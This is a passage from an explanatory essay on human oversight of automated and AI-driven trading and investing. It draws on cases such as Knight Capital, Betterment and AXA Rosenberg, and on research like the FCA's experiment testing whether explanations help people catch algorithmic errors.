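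Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that deal with this better than telling people to concentrate. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the AI's. Staff could regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs. A firm could also prevent people from approving actions they benefit from, which matters on a trading desk because the person best placed to judge a trade often has a stake in it.

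Another proposal is to plant known errors among the AI's recommendations and see how many the reviewers catch. Suppose a firm plants 20 errors and its staff find 12. If the planted errors resemble real ones, the staff are catching about 60% of real errors. If the system makes 10,000 recommendations a month and 1% are wrong, about 40 errors a month would get past the staff. The firm could use that figure and the cost of a typical error to decide whether the reviewers were worth having. It would need to run such tests away from the live market, or be certain to remove the planted errors before they became orders.

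Tests like these have drawbacks. Monitoring how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff may learn to perform well on whatever the firm measures. People may also dislike systems that force them to think harder. But a trading firm has more reason than most to accept these drawbacks, because without the tests it would find out how good its reviewers are from a real loss.

### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

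In 2026 some financial regulators began to say openly that checking the individual outputs of generative AI wouldn't be enough. Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, made the point in a May Risk.net article, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process in which the AI is used, as firms did before they had AI.

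In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an AI agent takes was unlikely to be realistic, and that firms might need more sophisticated ways of assigning accountability. She also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. At the time, trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so this was more a problem regulators expected than one they had already seen.

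Participants from banks and insurers also told the Bank of England in late 2025 that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, according to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Firms have a financial interest in this view, since having people review every action is expensive, but the figures from Knight's failure support it.

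Accountability for the whole process covers the slow decisions that reviews of individual orders miss. Someone responsible for the whole SMARS installation might have noticed that a technician had skipped a server, which nobody could have seen five days later by looking at a single child order.

But Knight already had a version of this accountability, and it failed. The Market Access Rule required the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with the rule. In March 2012 the chief executive instead signed a weaker statement, that Knight had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error. All of them believed the firm was complying.

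The reviews behind those signatures were the bigger problem. In its first assessment of its controls, Knight mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its others had adequate protection against errors.

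Holding a named senior person responsible is useful only if someone below them asks how the process could fail and has the authority to change it. A regulator that replaces checks on individual outputs with that person's yearly signature could end up with less oversight.

### Which actions should still need approval?

None of this justifies removing human approval altogether. The FSB's June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggests that having a person approve every decision may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. For AI agents that move money, especially customers' money, its suggestions include requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value.

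The final version, published in October, put more emphasis on human oversight of agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. This is compatible with officials' objections earlier in the year to relying on checks of individual outputs, because the triggers would limit those checks to the actions where a mistake would matter most.

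One reason to require human approval for only a few actions is staff time. If a system takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, reviewing them all would take 83 hours of work a day, most of it so tedious that reviewers would be tempted to approve actions without reading them. If only ten actions a day needed approval, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under two hours.

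Human approval beforehand is most valuable when nobody can undo the action later. A firm can repay a customer after a small pricing error, but it can't reliably buy back a large holding at the old price once its own sale has moved the market. The same reasoning applies to decisions that affect every later trade, such as releasing new code or raising a limit. These decisions are rare, and delaying them by a few minutes does little harm.

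A threshold based on the value of each order would have missed Knight's failure, because the 212 orders that set it off were small. So the threshold has to apply to the running total as well. But people can overlook a large total too. Citigroup's trader confirmed a sale of about $196 billion that was shown on the screen, which is a good argument for having a second person approve very large orders.

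Firms also have to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. For a new purchase, the safe choice is usually to wait. But a firm trying to reduce its losses in a falling market may lose more by waiting than by selling, so it needs to authorise a limited response in advance.

Stopping a faulty system shouldn't need approval, since every second of delay can be expensive. The decision to restart it is better left to a person, because by then the losses have stopped growing and there is time to find the cause. If Knight's limit had been able to cut off SMARS automatically, the staff could have spent the rest of the morning looking for the server the technician had missed.

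## Why do customers fail to notice when an automated service goes wrong?

Customers can miss a fault for years, whereas Knight's staff noticed a problem soon after the market opened, although they took much longer to identify it. From April 2016 to January 2019, a coding error at Betterment, a US firm whose software manages customers' portfolios, switched off a tax-saving service for at least 150 accounts whose owners had turned it on. Betterment learned of the error only after an outside investment adviser inquired.

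To catch an error by an automated trading service, a customer has to know that the software made a decision, or failed to make one. She also needs a record of what it did and enough knowledge to compare that with what it should have done. Even then, she has little reason to bother unless she can recover enough money to justify the effort. Financial knowledge helps her judge what the software should have done, but it doesn't give her the records or increase the sum at stake.

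### A tax service that did less than it promised

Betterment's tax-loss harvesting service looks for funds in a customer's account that have fallen in value. It sells one and buys a similar fund, so the customer keeps roughly the same investments but has a loss to set against her taxable gains. Suppose she paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $9,000. Selling it produces a $1,000 loss, and if she pays 15% tax on gains, she can save $150 this year. She may only be postponing part of that tax, because the replacement fund has a lower purchase price and could produce a larger taxable gain later.

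The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, puts customers' lost tax benefits at about $4 million:

| What went wrong | When | Customers or accounts that lost out | Total loss | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software scanned accounts every other day instead of daily | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
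| The software skipped some sales for customers who combined Betterment's own portfolio with an outside manager's | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million | $310 |
| Two coding errors switched the service off | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | $1,570 |

In every case the software failed to do something, and an omission is hard to see. When the service sold a fund, Betterment emailed the customer to say that the service "works hard for you automatically, every day". When the service found no loss worth taking, it made no trade and the customer got no such email. A customer whose service was off therefore saw the same thing as one whose service had found nothing to sell. Only a long period without emails, especially after the market fell, might have made a customer suspicious.

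Asking for the records might not have helped customers. Betterment hadn't kept accurate records from March 2016 to October 2017, so when SEC staff asked, it couldn't tell them which customers had turned the service on at certain times. For a later period, it couldn't say which customers had chosen an outside manager's portfolio.

A careful customer would also have misunderstood what the software should do. Betterment's website still described daily scans, and a white paper on the service estimated its benefits on that basis. In July 2018 the firm added a clause to its contract saying that it didn't guarantee how often it would harvest losses and wasn't liable for failing to harvest one. It didn't tell existing customers. Under the contract, they were responsible for checking the website from time to time for changes.

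The software was probably right to skip these sales. US tax rules disallow a loss if the investor buys a substantially identical investment within 30 days of the sale, so a customer could lose the tax benefit if Betterment's portfolio sold a fund and the outside manager's portfolio then bought it. But Betterment didn't tell customers that combining portfolios could reduce their tax savings. A customer who had known might have chosen a single portfolio.

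A customer would have had to do a lot of work to compare what happened with what should have happened. For the missed scans, she would have had to find the days when the software didn't look at her account, check which funds were below their purchase price and work out whether the losses had disappeared by the next scan. She would then have had to apply the software's other conditions and her own tax rate. Betterment did not analyze the effect on customers when it reduced the scans. After finding the error that affected joint trust accounts, it wrongly concluded that nobody had lost out.

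Still, outsiders' questions did expose both coding errors. A client's inquiry in June 2018 led Betterment to the one in joint trust accounts, which had lasted more than two and a half years. Betterment discovered the other after the outside adviser asked about the level of harvesting in its clients' accounts. An adviser with several clients at Betterment may have noticed that something was missing more easily than a customer with one account.

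After the adviser asked about the skipped sales, Betterment credited the adviser's clients with about $9,000 but paid nothing to other customers in the same position. When it emailed customers about the error the adviser had uncovered, it mentioned only missed opportunities in 2018, even though it knew the error had lasted nearly three years. A customer who trusted that email would have underestimated her loss.

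### Why a $160 loss goes unchallenged

Spread over 25,000 accounts, $4 million is $160 each, enough for about half an hour of an expert's time if the expert charged $300 an hour. Even the average loss from the coding errors, $1,570, would pay for only about five hours, perhaps not enough to reconstruct several years of missed trades. The full $4 million would pay for more than 13,000 hours, so an investigation that wasn't worth the money for one customer could have been well worth it for all of them together.

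The average also overstates the typical loss. Betterment (2023) expected the median payment to affected customers to be less than $100.

A customer has even less reason to investigate because she doesn't know whether she has lost anything. More than 275,000 accounts had used the service by January 2023. Dividing the $4 million among them gives about $15 each, a rough estimate of the loss a customer could have expected before investigating. The figure would be somewhat higher for accounts open during the problems, since some of the 275,000 began using the service after Betterment had fixed them.

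The loss also would not have stood out in her finances. For a customer with $50,000 invested, losing $76 over three and a quarter years is about 0.05% a year, and share prices often move by more than that in a few minutes. Because the loss was a missed tax saving, it would have appeared in a slightly higher tax bill, where few people would think to look for a software fault.

### What investors know

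Many investors would also struggle to say what a service should have done. *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey for the FINRA Foundation of 2,861 people with investments outside retirement accounts, conducted in the second half of 2024. They correctly answered an average of 5.3 out of 11 questions about investing.

Respondents did worst on a question about buying on margin, which means investing with money borrowed from a broker. An investor puts in $500, borrows another $500 and buys $1,000 of shares, then sells them after they fall by half. She has nothing left, because the shares are worth $500 and she owes $500. Only 20% of respondents got this right, while 31% chose $250, which would be correct if she had invested only her own $500.

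Among people who had bought on margin, 75% gave a wrong answer when asked how a 50% fall would affect a buyer's stake. A broker's software may sell these customers' holdings if the holdings no longer cover the loan. Someone who doesn't realise that such a fall would wipe out her stake will struggle to judge whether the software sold too early. Options traders did little better on a question about options. When asked to value an option on its last day, 22% answered correctly and 54% gave a wrong answer.

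The survey also suggests that customers overlook things that happen automatically. Only 45% of people who owned mutual funds or exchange-traded funds said they paid fund fees, and 41% said they didn't. Nearly all such funds charge fees, but they deduct them from the fund's assets instead of sending a bill. One in five respondents believed they paid no investment fees at all.

Only 11% of investors surveyed said they read disclosures about their investments in full, down from 19% in 2015, and another 31% skimmed them. Reading more would help only if the disclosures were accurate. A Betterment customer who studied the firm's white paper in 2017 would have been more confident, wrongly, that the software checked her account every day.

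Confidence is also an unreliable guide to knowledge. Most respondents (56%) rated their own knowledge highly. On average, they gave more correct answers than people who rated their knowledge as low (6.0 against 4.1), but also more wrong ones (3.5 against 2.8), because they were less inclined to say they didn't know. A customer who is confidently wrong about margin loans could easily dispute a correct sale or accept a faulty one.

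These figures measure general knowledge of investing, and Lin and colleagues didn't test whether people with higher scores notice more software errors. Knowledge probably helps when the rule is public and a customer can see what the software did. But even a customer who answered all 11 questions correctly would not have known that Betterment had halved its scans.

### Professional investors had the same problem

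AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a model that chose investments largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated what companies were worth, another measured risk, and an "optimiser" combined the two into a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk model, and the programmers who connected it to the optimiser made a mistake. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the optimiser did not convert them to the same scale. A 5% risk written as 0.05 looks a hundred times smaller than one written as 5, so the optimiser gave far too little weight to risks that many companies share, such as those affecting a whole industry.

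The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes clients who complained that their portfolios were performing badly and held too much in certain industries. In June 2009 an employee found an error that was partly responsible for the poor results. A senior official told staff to keep quiet about it and not to fix it yet. The next month the firm told a client that market volatility explained the results.

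The senior official was Barr Rosenberg, the model's original developer and the group's chairman. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) says that only he and a small, undisclosed group of employees had full access to the code. He settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid a $2.5 million penalty and accepted a ban from the industry.

AXA Rosenberg's clients came closer to detecting the fault in its model than most retail customers could. They knew what the model had bought, could compare it with what they expected, and spotted a pattern that was a real sign of the fault. But without the code they couldn't tell a broken model from a sound one in a bad period. US shares had lost more than a third of their value in 2008, so volatility was a believable explanation.

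People inside the firm also had trouble discovering the error. A research team in London began testing the model in early 2009 because of the clients' concerns, but colleagues who knew about the error didn't admit it until September. That month the investment committee approved the correction for US portfolios, though some members didn't know they were correcting an error. In October a director asked about the model's performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The group's chief executive found out in late November, and clients found out in April 2010, three years after the error began.

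The error cost 608 portfolios $216.8 million, an average of about $357,000 each. Unlike the Betterment customers, these clients had losses large enough to justify paying an expert, but they had no access to the code. Without it, an expert could have confirmed only that a portfolio held too many shares in one industry, which the client already knew.

Even the average loss of $357,000 was small compared with a client's whole portfolio. AXA Rosenberg managed about $70 billion at the end of 2009, according to *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (Stempel, 2011). Across 1,421 portfolios, that is about $49 million each, so the average loss was roughly 0.7% of an average portfolio. This comparison is rough because the affected portfolios may have been larger or smaller than the rest.

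Some of AXA Rosenberg's institutional clients invested money for ordinary savers. A mutual fund was among the clients that received false assurances about the model, and four pension funds later led a lawsuit against the firm. A teacher saving for retirement could have lost money through AXA Rosenberg without having heard of it.

The firm running the models can itself be deceived, as allegedly happened at Two Sigma, which also served professional investors. In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against the firm over its inadequate oversight of changes to live models. FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025) describes separate charges that September against Jian Wu, who built models for the firm. The SEC alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his own pay.

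If the allegations are true, a client allowed to inspect those models in October 2021 would have learned little about the versions that ran afterwards. Access to a model is useful only if it includes a reliable record of later changes.

### When the firm can't fully explain its own model

The employee at AXA Rosenberg could find the error because the optimiser should have put all the risk figures on the same scale, and the code showed that it hadn't. There may be no such clear test for trading systems that use machine learning. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* contrasts them with older systems, in which traders and programmers wrote the rules. A machine-learning system develops its own rules from data, so staff have no written rule to compare with what it does.

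In *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems in automated trading*, the sociologist Borch examined how machine learning affects the relationship between people who delegate decisions and those who carry them out. The person who delegates usually knows less, which makes it hard to tell whether the other is doing a good job. Borch found that with some forms of machine learning, people lack insight into how and why the system produces its trading rules. The client then depends on a firm that doesn't fully understand the system either. The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) describes these systems as increasingly opaque even to their designers.

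Trading firms don't let academics see their source code, although *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty* says that people have exaggerated the industry's secrecy. Researchers can learn how well staff say they understand a model, but they can't check those accounts against the code.

Firms can avoid part of the problem by judging a model on its results, as FMSB recommends, but a customer has far fewer results to judge. Suppose a fault lowers a portfolio's return by one percentage point a year, and that for unrelated reasons the annual return typically differs from its benchmark by five points in either direction. The random part of the average return shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so it would take 100 years to fall to half a point (5 ÷ 10). The one-point shortfall would then be twice the random variation, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.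 A firm with 100 such portfolios could reach that threshold in one year if their returns varied independently. In practice they partly move together, so the firm would need longer, but it would still have a large advantage over the customer.

Betterment's engineers could have described each fault in a sentence or two, so opaque models don't explain what happened there. The main obstacle for customers of services like that is that the firm doesn't give them accurate information, and the firm can largely fix this itself.

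### Can competition and supervision protect customers who don't notice?

Most people use services they can't inspect, and they may not need to inspect them if someone else holds the provider to account. Unhappy customers can leave for a rival, and a regulator can look for faults that customers miss. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a Betterment customer understands tax-loss harvesting.

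Betterment's own figures partly support this argument. The company estimates that the service has saved customers hundreds of millions of dollars in tax, and says the problems involved less than 1% of the losses it harvested. If so, most customers did well without checking anything, but 700 accounts lost an average of $1,570 because the service was off.

Firms can lose a lot of business once customers learn of an error. Stempel reports that AXA Rosenberg's assets fell from about $70 billion to $29 billion by June 2011, partly because clients withdrew money over the coding error. The pension funds' lawsuit led to a proposed $65 million settlement, in addition to what the SEC had obtained.

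The same threat gives a firm a reason to hide its mistakes. Rosenberg owned or controlled 21% of the group, so he had a lot to lose if clients left. Competition encourages a firm to avoid errors only when the firm can't easily hide them. It works better for things outsiders can compare, such as advertised fees or the prices different brokers get for identical orders. A missed tax saving is much harder to compare because it depends on each customer's purchases and tax position.

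Supervision played a part in both cases. According to the SEC (2023), its examination of Betterment led to the investigation, and its specialists in quantitative analysis helped with the investigation. AXA Rosenberg told SEC staff about its error at the end of the first day of an examination, and told clients two weeks later.

A regulator can overcome several barriers that stop a customer, because it can demand records, employ experts and add up thousands of small losses. Betterment's $9 million penalty went into a fund for affected customers, who didn't have to prove the fault themselves.

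A regulator also depends on the firm's records. In a case about excessive management fees, SEC staff concluded they had everything they needed to calculate each investor's loss, but at Betterment, some of the records that would have shown who had turned on the service didn't exist.

Supervision can also be slow. Betterment reduced its scans in January 2016, and the SEC's order came more than seven years later. According to InvestmentNews' *Betterment pays $9 million to settle SEC charges over tax-loss harvesting*, the SEC reported in November 2021 that nearly every automated adviser it had examined was falling short on compliance. Some of them may not have cost customers money, but the finding suggests that competition and earlier supervision hadn't been enough to make them follow the rules.

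The objection is therefore strongest when a fault affects results that outsiders can compare, or when a regulator examines firms regularly and they keep good records for each customer. It is weakest when a fault affects a small group and barely changes the average. At Betterment, for example, a fault affected just over 600 joint trust accounts, about 0.2% of all the accounts that ever used the service, and lasted until one client asked about it.

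## Do explanations help ordinary people spot errors?

Betterment's customers had little chance of noticing that the firm had halved how often it ran its scans, because its website still described them as daily. One remedy would be to make firms explain what their software does, and the law already entitles customers to an explanation in some cases. But an explanation protects customers only if it helps them recognize wrong decisions.

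The best evidence comes from a UK experiment that used credit card applications rather than trades. People who learned more about how an algorithm worked were slightly better at noticing wrong data, but worse at noticing faulty reasoning and worse at spotting errors overall.

### Five kinds of explanation

If a trading app sends a customer an alert urging her to buy a share, the firm could explain the alert in at least five ways.

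| Kind of explanation | What the customer might learn |
| --- | --- |
| The data used | The app had her trading history, her recent activity in the app and the share's price |
| The factors that mattered | Her recent activity counted most and made the alert more likely |
| The exact rule | The app sends this alert when a share falls by 5% and the customer has opened the app at least three times that week |
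| The smallest change that would have altered the result (a counterfactual) | She would not have received the alert if she had opened the app only twice |
| Shapley values | Her activity added 30 points to the alert's score and the share's volatility added 20 |

A complex model may have no rule short enough to print, but a firm can still produce counterfactuals and Shapley values for it by feeding it different inputs and recording the outputs.

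Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. To find a counterfactual like this, a program searches for the input most similar to the real one that leads to a different result. Someone has to decide what "similar" means. If the applicant could also have succeeded by closing a credit card, the program needs a rule for whether that is a smaller change than earning another $5,000.

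### How Shapley values divide a score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. In the alert example, the players are the factors and the winnings are the score.

Suppose the score starts at zero. Volatility alone adds 10 points and recent app activity alone adds 20, but together they add 50, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate effects. To divide the total between them, the method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes.

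| Order | Points added by volatility | Points added by app activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volatility first | 10 | 40 |
| App activity first | 30 | 20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The shares add up to the full 50 points. With 20 factors there would be more than a million combinations to check, so firms usually estimate the shares from a sample (Cielak, 2026, *Predictive Data Analytics in Retail Trading*).

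Shapley values are easy to misread. A customer who sees that volatility contributed 20 of the 50 points might assume that the score would have been 30 in a calm market. It would have been 20, because the bonus for the combination would have disappeared as well. If the app sends alerts only for scores above 25, she would wrongly conclude that she would have received this one anyway. A counterfactual would have correctly shown that a calm market would have produced no alert. Neither kind of explanation would show whether the share deserved a score of 50.

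### Knowing the reason and showing the mistake

The XYZ customer could read how her broker chose a market maker but couldn't use that to contest her price. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that research on holding algorithms to account has confused explaining a decision with contesting it.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion about counterfactuals and other standard methods. Suppose an explanation shows that a rejected applicant would have had a better chance of approval if she had asked for a larger loan. This suggests a flaw in the model, but the flaw may affect only people whose details differ slightly from hers, so her own rejection could still be correct.

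One paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should, by a firm's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision about a customer. The firm may have used incorrect data about her, or overlooked information that would have changed the result. Other models, just as well supported as the firm's, may also reach different decisions about her. The customer can sometimes supply the correct data or missing information herself, but she would need the firm's help to find out what other models would have decided.

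Huang and Grote distinguish between changing a future decision and overturning a past one. Counterfactual explanations are better suited to the first. If a broker's software sells a customer's shares to cover her loan, she might learn that it would not have done so if she had held another $500 in cash. That is useful for next time, but if the software sold because it had the wrong price for one of her shares, the explanation wouldn't reveal the error.

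Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask a model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. The customer could enter the price she saw on the exchange and ask whether the software would still have sold. If the answer was no, she would have good reason to think the broker had used a different price. But she would need to suspect the price first, and she might use up her few questions on something else.

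### The FCA's experiment

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 8,860 UK adults could spot mistakes in credit decisions. Participants imagined they had applied for a credit card. For each of five applications, they saw an applicant's profile, which the researchers told them to treat as true, and the lender's decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know.

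The researchers warned everyone that the algorithm could make errors, and paid them for each correct answer. All participants judged the same five applications, in random order. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of explanation:

- The data list showed six pieces of information available to the algorithm, including any it had not used. It also gave their sources and the averages for past applicants.
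- The factor list showed only the information the algorithm had used, how important each item was, and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- The combined list added the sources and averages to the factor list.
- The fourth kind was the combined list with the exact rule, such as rejecting anyone with a debt collection account opened in the past 24 months.

The algorithm was a simple decision tree the researchers built from real credit files to predict missed payments. It correctly accepted one application, correctly rejected another, and wrongly rejected the other three. In one of these three, the lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, the algorithm gave too much weight to a single debt collection account and rejected someone earning £180,000. In the last, it ignored relevant factors, including the applicant's income of £280,000.

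The table shows the percentage of people who judged each application correctly after seeing the data list, and how many percentage points higher or lower each of the other groups scored.

| Application | Data list | Factor list | Combined list | Combined list and rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
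| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant factors ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how people judged the two correct decisions. They had a large effect on the two cases of faulty logic, and the rule reduced accuracy the most. The last two groups saw the same message except for the rule, so Belton and colleagues could measure its effect separately. The rule reduced the share of correct judgements by 12 percentage points when the algorithm relied too much on one factor, by 5 when it ignored relevant factors, and by 2 when the data was wrong.

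### Why the data list helped with one kind of error and not the other

Belton and colleagues suggest that wrong data is easier to notice when there is less to read. The messages reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) fit this idea. The false debt collection account was one of six rows in the data list but the only row in the factor list. Someone with the data list had to compare all six rows with the profile to find it.

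In the data-list group, 92% of people challenged the decision, only 2 points fewer than in the factor-list group. But the lender warned in its messages that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason. Among those who challenged, 69% of the data-list group correctly blamed wrong data, compared with 80% of the factor-list group. Multiplying by the share who challenged suggests that about 64% of the data-list group both challenged the decision and gave the right reason, against about 76% of the factor-list group, a gap of 12 points.

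The results for faulty logic are harder to explain. People with the data list were more likely to challenge the decision, which the FCA's *Credit where credit is due* summary page describes as surprising. The factor list should have made the algorithm's overreliance on one factor easier to see, because it showed that the algorithm had considered only that factor. The data list didn't reveal which of its six items the algorithm had used.

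The researchers' second hypothesis is that explaining the algorithm's logic encourages people to check whether it followed that logic rather than whether the logic made sense. People who read the rule could see that the applicant had one debt collection account and that the rule rejected anyone with one, so the decision looked correct. People given the data list had no rule to apply. They saw a high income, low credit use and no late payments next to a rejection, and had to rely on their own judgement. Everyone had seen the £180,000 income in the profile, but only the data list repeated it in the lender's message.

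Part of the difference may simply be due to a warning in the data-list message that the algorithm did not always consider all the information shown. This was a strong hint about the errors in the two faulty-logic cases, and the other messages didn't include it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the list.

Even with the data list, many people couldn't say what was wrong. When the algorithm had ignored relevant factors, 51% challenged the decision and 61% of those chose the right reason, so only about 31% did both, compared with about 14% of the group that saw the rule. The results are less clear when the algorithm gave one factor too much weight. Only 19% of challengers with the data list chose that reason, but most people in every group chose the closely related complaint that the algorithm had ignored something important, which a reasonable complaints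 department would probably also accept.

### More confident and less accurate

People who learned more about the algorithm were more satisfied with the information they received. Of those who saw only the data list, 62% felt they had enough information, compared with 78% of those who also saw the rule. The share who felt confident about disagreeing with a decision rose from 72% to 76%, but the share of correct judgements fell from 82% to 75%.

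Belton and colleagues think that a detailed account of an algorithm's logic lets people work out how it reached a decision, which makes them feel able to assess that decision. But a customer who follows each step from a rule to a result may only have confirmed that the algorithm did what it was designed to do. She may feel that she has checked the result even if the rule is bad.

The wording of the question weakens this finding a little. The FCA asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone could feel confident about challenging a lender and still be poor at spotting errors. The answers show that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, but they don't prove that people overestimated their ability to find errors.

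The rule may also have confused people about who made the decision. Every message explained that the algorithm only helped the lender's staff and did not reject applications on its own. Afterwards, 46% of the data-list group described this process correctly, compared with 34% of those who saw the rule. One likely reason is that the rule ended with an instruction to accept or reject the application, which made it sound as though the algorithm made the final decision.

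### How far the results apply to trading

The main limit on applying this experiment to trading is that it used simplified credit decisions. The data list worked because people could use their own common sense, and most people have some idea whether a person earning £180,000 can repay a credit card. Far fewer could tell from a list of tax lots or share prices that software had sold the wrong fund, so the data list may work less well in trading.

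A rule might be more useful in trading than it was here, though. The algorithm in the experiment always followed its stated rule, even when the data was wrong, so knowing the rule could not help anyone catch a violation. Betterment's software did not always do what it was supposed to do. A customer who knew that it was supposed to scan her account every day, and who had an accurate log of the scans, could have found the fault by comparing them.

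The study also lacked a group that received no explanation, because the researchers reasoned that judging a decision with no information about it would reveal little. The results therefore show which of the four explanations worked better than others, but not whether any was better than no explanation.

The correct answers depended partly on the researchers' predictions of who would miss a payment. The applicant earning £280,000 had a late payment, was using 80% of her credit limit and had paid off only 2% of her credit. A participant who accepted her rejection may have been cautious rather than careless, and real lenders consider more than the risk of a missed payment.

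The mix of cases was unusual too. Three of the four rejections were wrong, so a person who challenged every rejection without reading anything would have scored 80%, better than the average in three of the four groups. People didn't do this, since about 94% accepted the correct rejection. But that case was easy, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of her credit limit. The experiment doesn't show how often the data list would lead people to challenge correct decisions in less obvious cases.

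False alarms would matter much more in practice, where errors are presumably rarer. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions against its customers and 10 of them are wrong. If customers challenged 77% of the wrong decisions and 6% of the right ones, the firm would receive about 8 justified complaints and 59 mistaken ones. Its staff might start to assume that complaints are unfounded.

Belton and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the experiment to test their two hypotheses, and that the results may depend on the product, the five cases and the use of tables instead of charts. They recommend testing explanations where firms will use them, and measuring what people decide as well as what they think of the explanation.

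### Ratings of explanations for trading agents

Portelli (2026) studied explanations of actual trading software in a University of Malta master's dissertation, *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*. Portelli trained AI agents to trade the 30 shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average and charted the factors behind their decisions. Large language models then turned the results into written explanations.

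Twelve novices, all with some background in finance or trading, looked at seven pairs of charts and written explanations. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 4.08 for clarity, 3.92 for how well they could act on the explanations and 3.75 for trust. Their average trust rating was lower, at 3.13, when they were asked about relying on individual examples in real trading. Eleven of the 12 wanted a trading assistant to give them both charts and text.

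These ratings are useful for choosing a format, though with 12 people a single answer changes a percentage by about eight points. They can't show whether the explanations help people catch errors, because nobody asked the participants to find any. A person can find an explanation clear even when it, or the decision behind it, is wrong. In the FCA's experiment, the explanation that most people found sufficient also led to the most mistakes.

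One of the seven examples in the dissertation was a small decision tree, a set of simple rules that imitates an agent's choices to buy, hold or sell. Eight of the 12 participants found the chart of the tree easier to understand than the text. But trees of this kind matched the agents' decisions only about 49% to 58% of the time, so a customer who used one to check a trade could easily think the agent had broken a rule that it wasn't using.

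The written explanations could also mention factors that weren't in the record of the decision. In Portelli's automated check, these made up from under 1% to about 44% of the factors mentioned, depending on the language model, the intended reader and the instructions. Portelli treats these figures as rough because the check could misclassify some statements. The check also couldn't verify the numbers in the explanations or whether a factor had caused the trade.

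A study of whether people catch errors would have to include deliberate ones, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for testing staff. Researchers could show some participants an explanation that names the wrong factor, or a trade based on an incorrect price.

### Would it help to explain prompts to trade?

Cielak, a law student at New York University, proposes that US brokers explain the prompts that encourage customers to trade. In Cielak's example, Nvidia's shares fall by 5% and a trading app urges Margaret, a software engineer, to buy before the opportunity disappears. She could then open two statements, one on why the app prompted her and one on why its model favours Nvidia. Each would list up to seven factors with their estimated Shapley values.

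Some of this could be valuable to Margaret. In Cielak's specimen, the largest factor in the first statement is her habit of trading more when markets fall, at +20%. She would learn from this that the app had contacted her partly because she was likely to respond, which might make her pause.

Cielak points to cases where disclosure has worked. After US retirement plans had to start giving members a standard summary of fees in 2012, members moved money to cheaper funds. When brokers had to disclose their markups on some small bond trades, those markups fell by 5%. But fees and markups are prices, and anyone can see that a lower price is better. Margaret has no such way to judge whether "+10%" for recent volatility is a good reason to buy. She might mistake it for a forecast of her profit.

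The specimen also contains an error of the kind the statements should help people find. It gives Margaret's need for a "small-cap tech stock" as a reason to recommend Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the world. Cielak defines small-cap companies as those generally worth less than $5 billion. Margaret could catch the error if she knew Nvidia's size and read the sixth item on the list. The FCA's results suggest that a short list of factors would help a little with wrong data like this, although her list would have seven items and the experiment's had one.

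Margaret would find it harder to catch something missing from the list. For example, she might need the money for rent next month, or owe tax if she sold another holding to pay for the shares. In the FCA's experiment, people who saw only the factors an algorithm had used were 11 points less likely to notice that it had left out something relevant. That figure may not apply to Margaret, because she is deciding whether to trade, not whether to challenge a decision. But a list of seven reasons for buying Nvidia could easily draw her attention away from factors the app didn't take into account.

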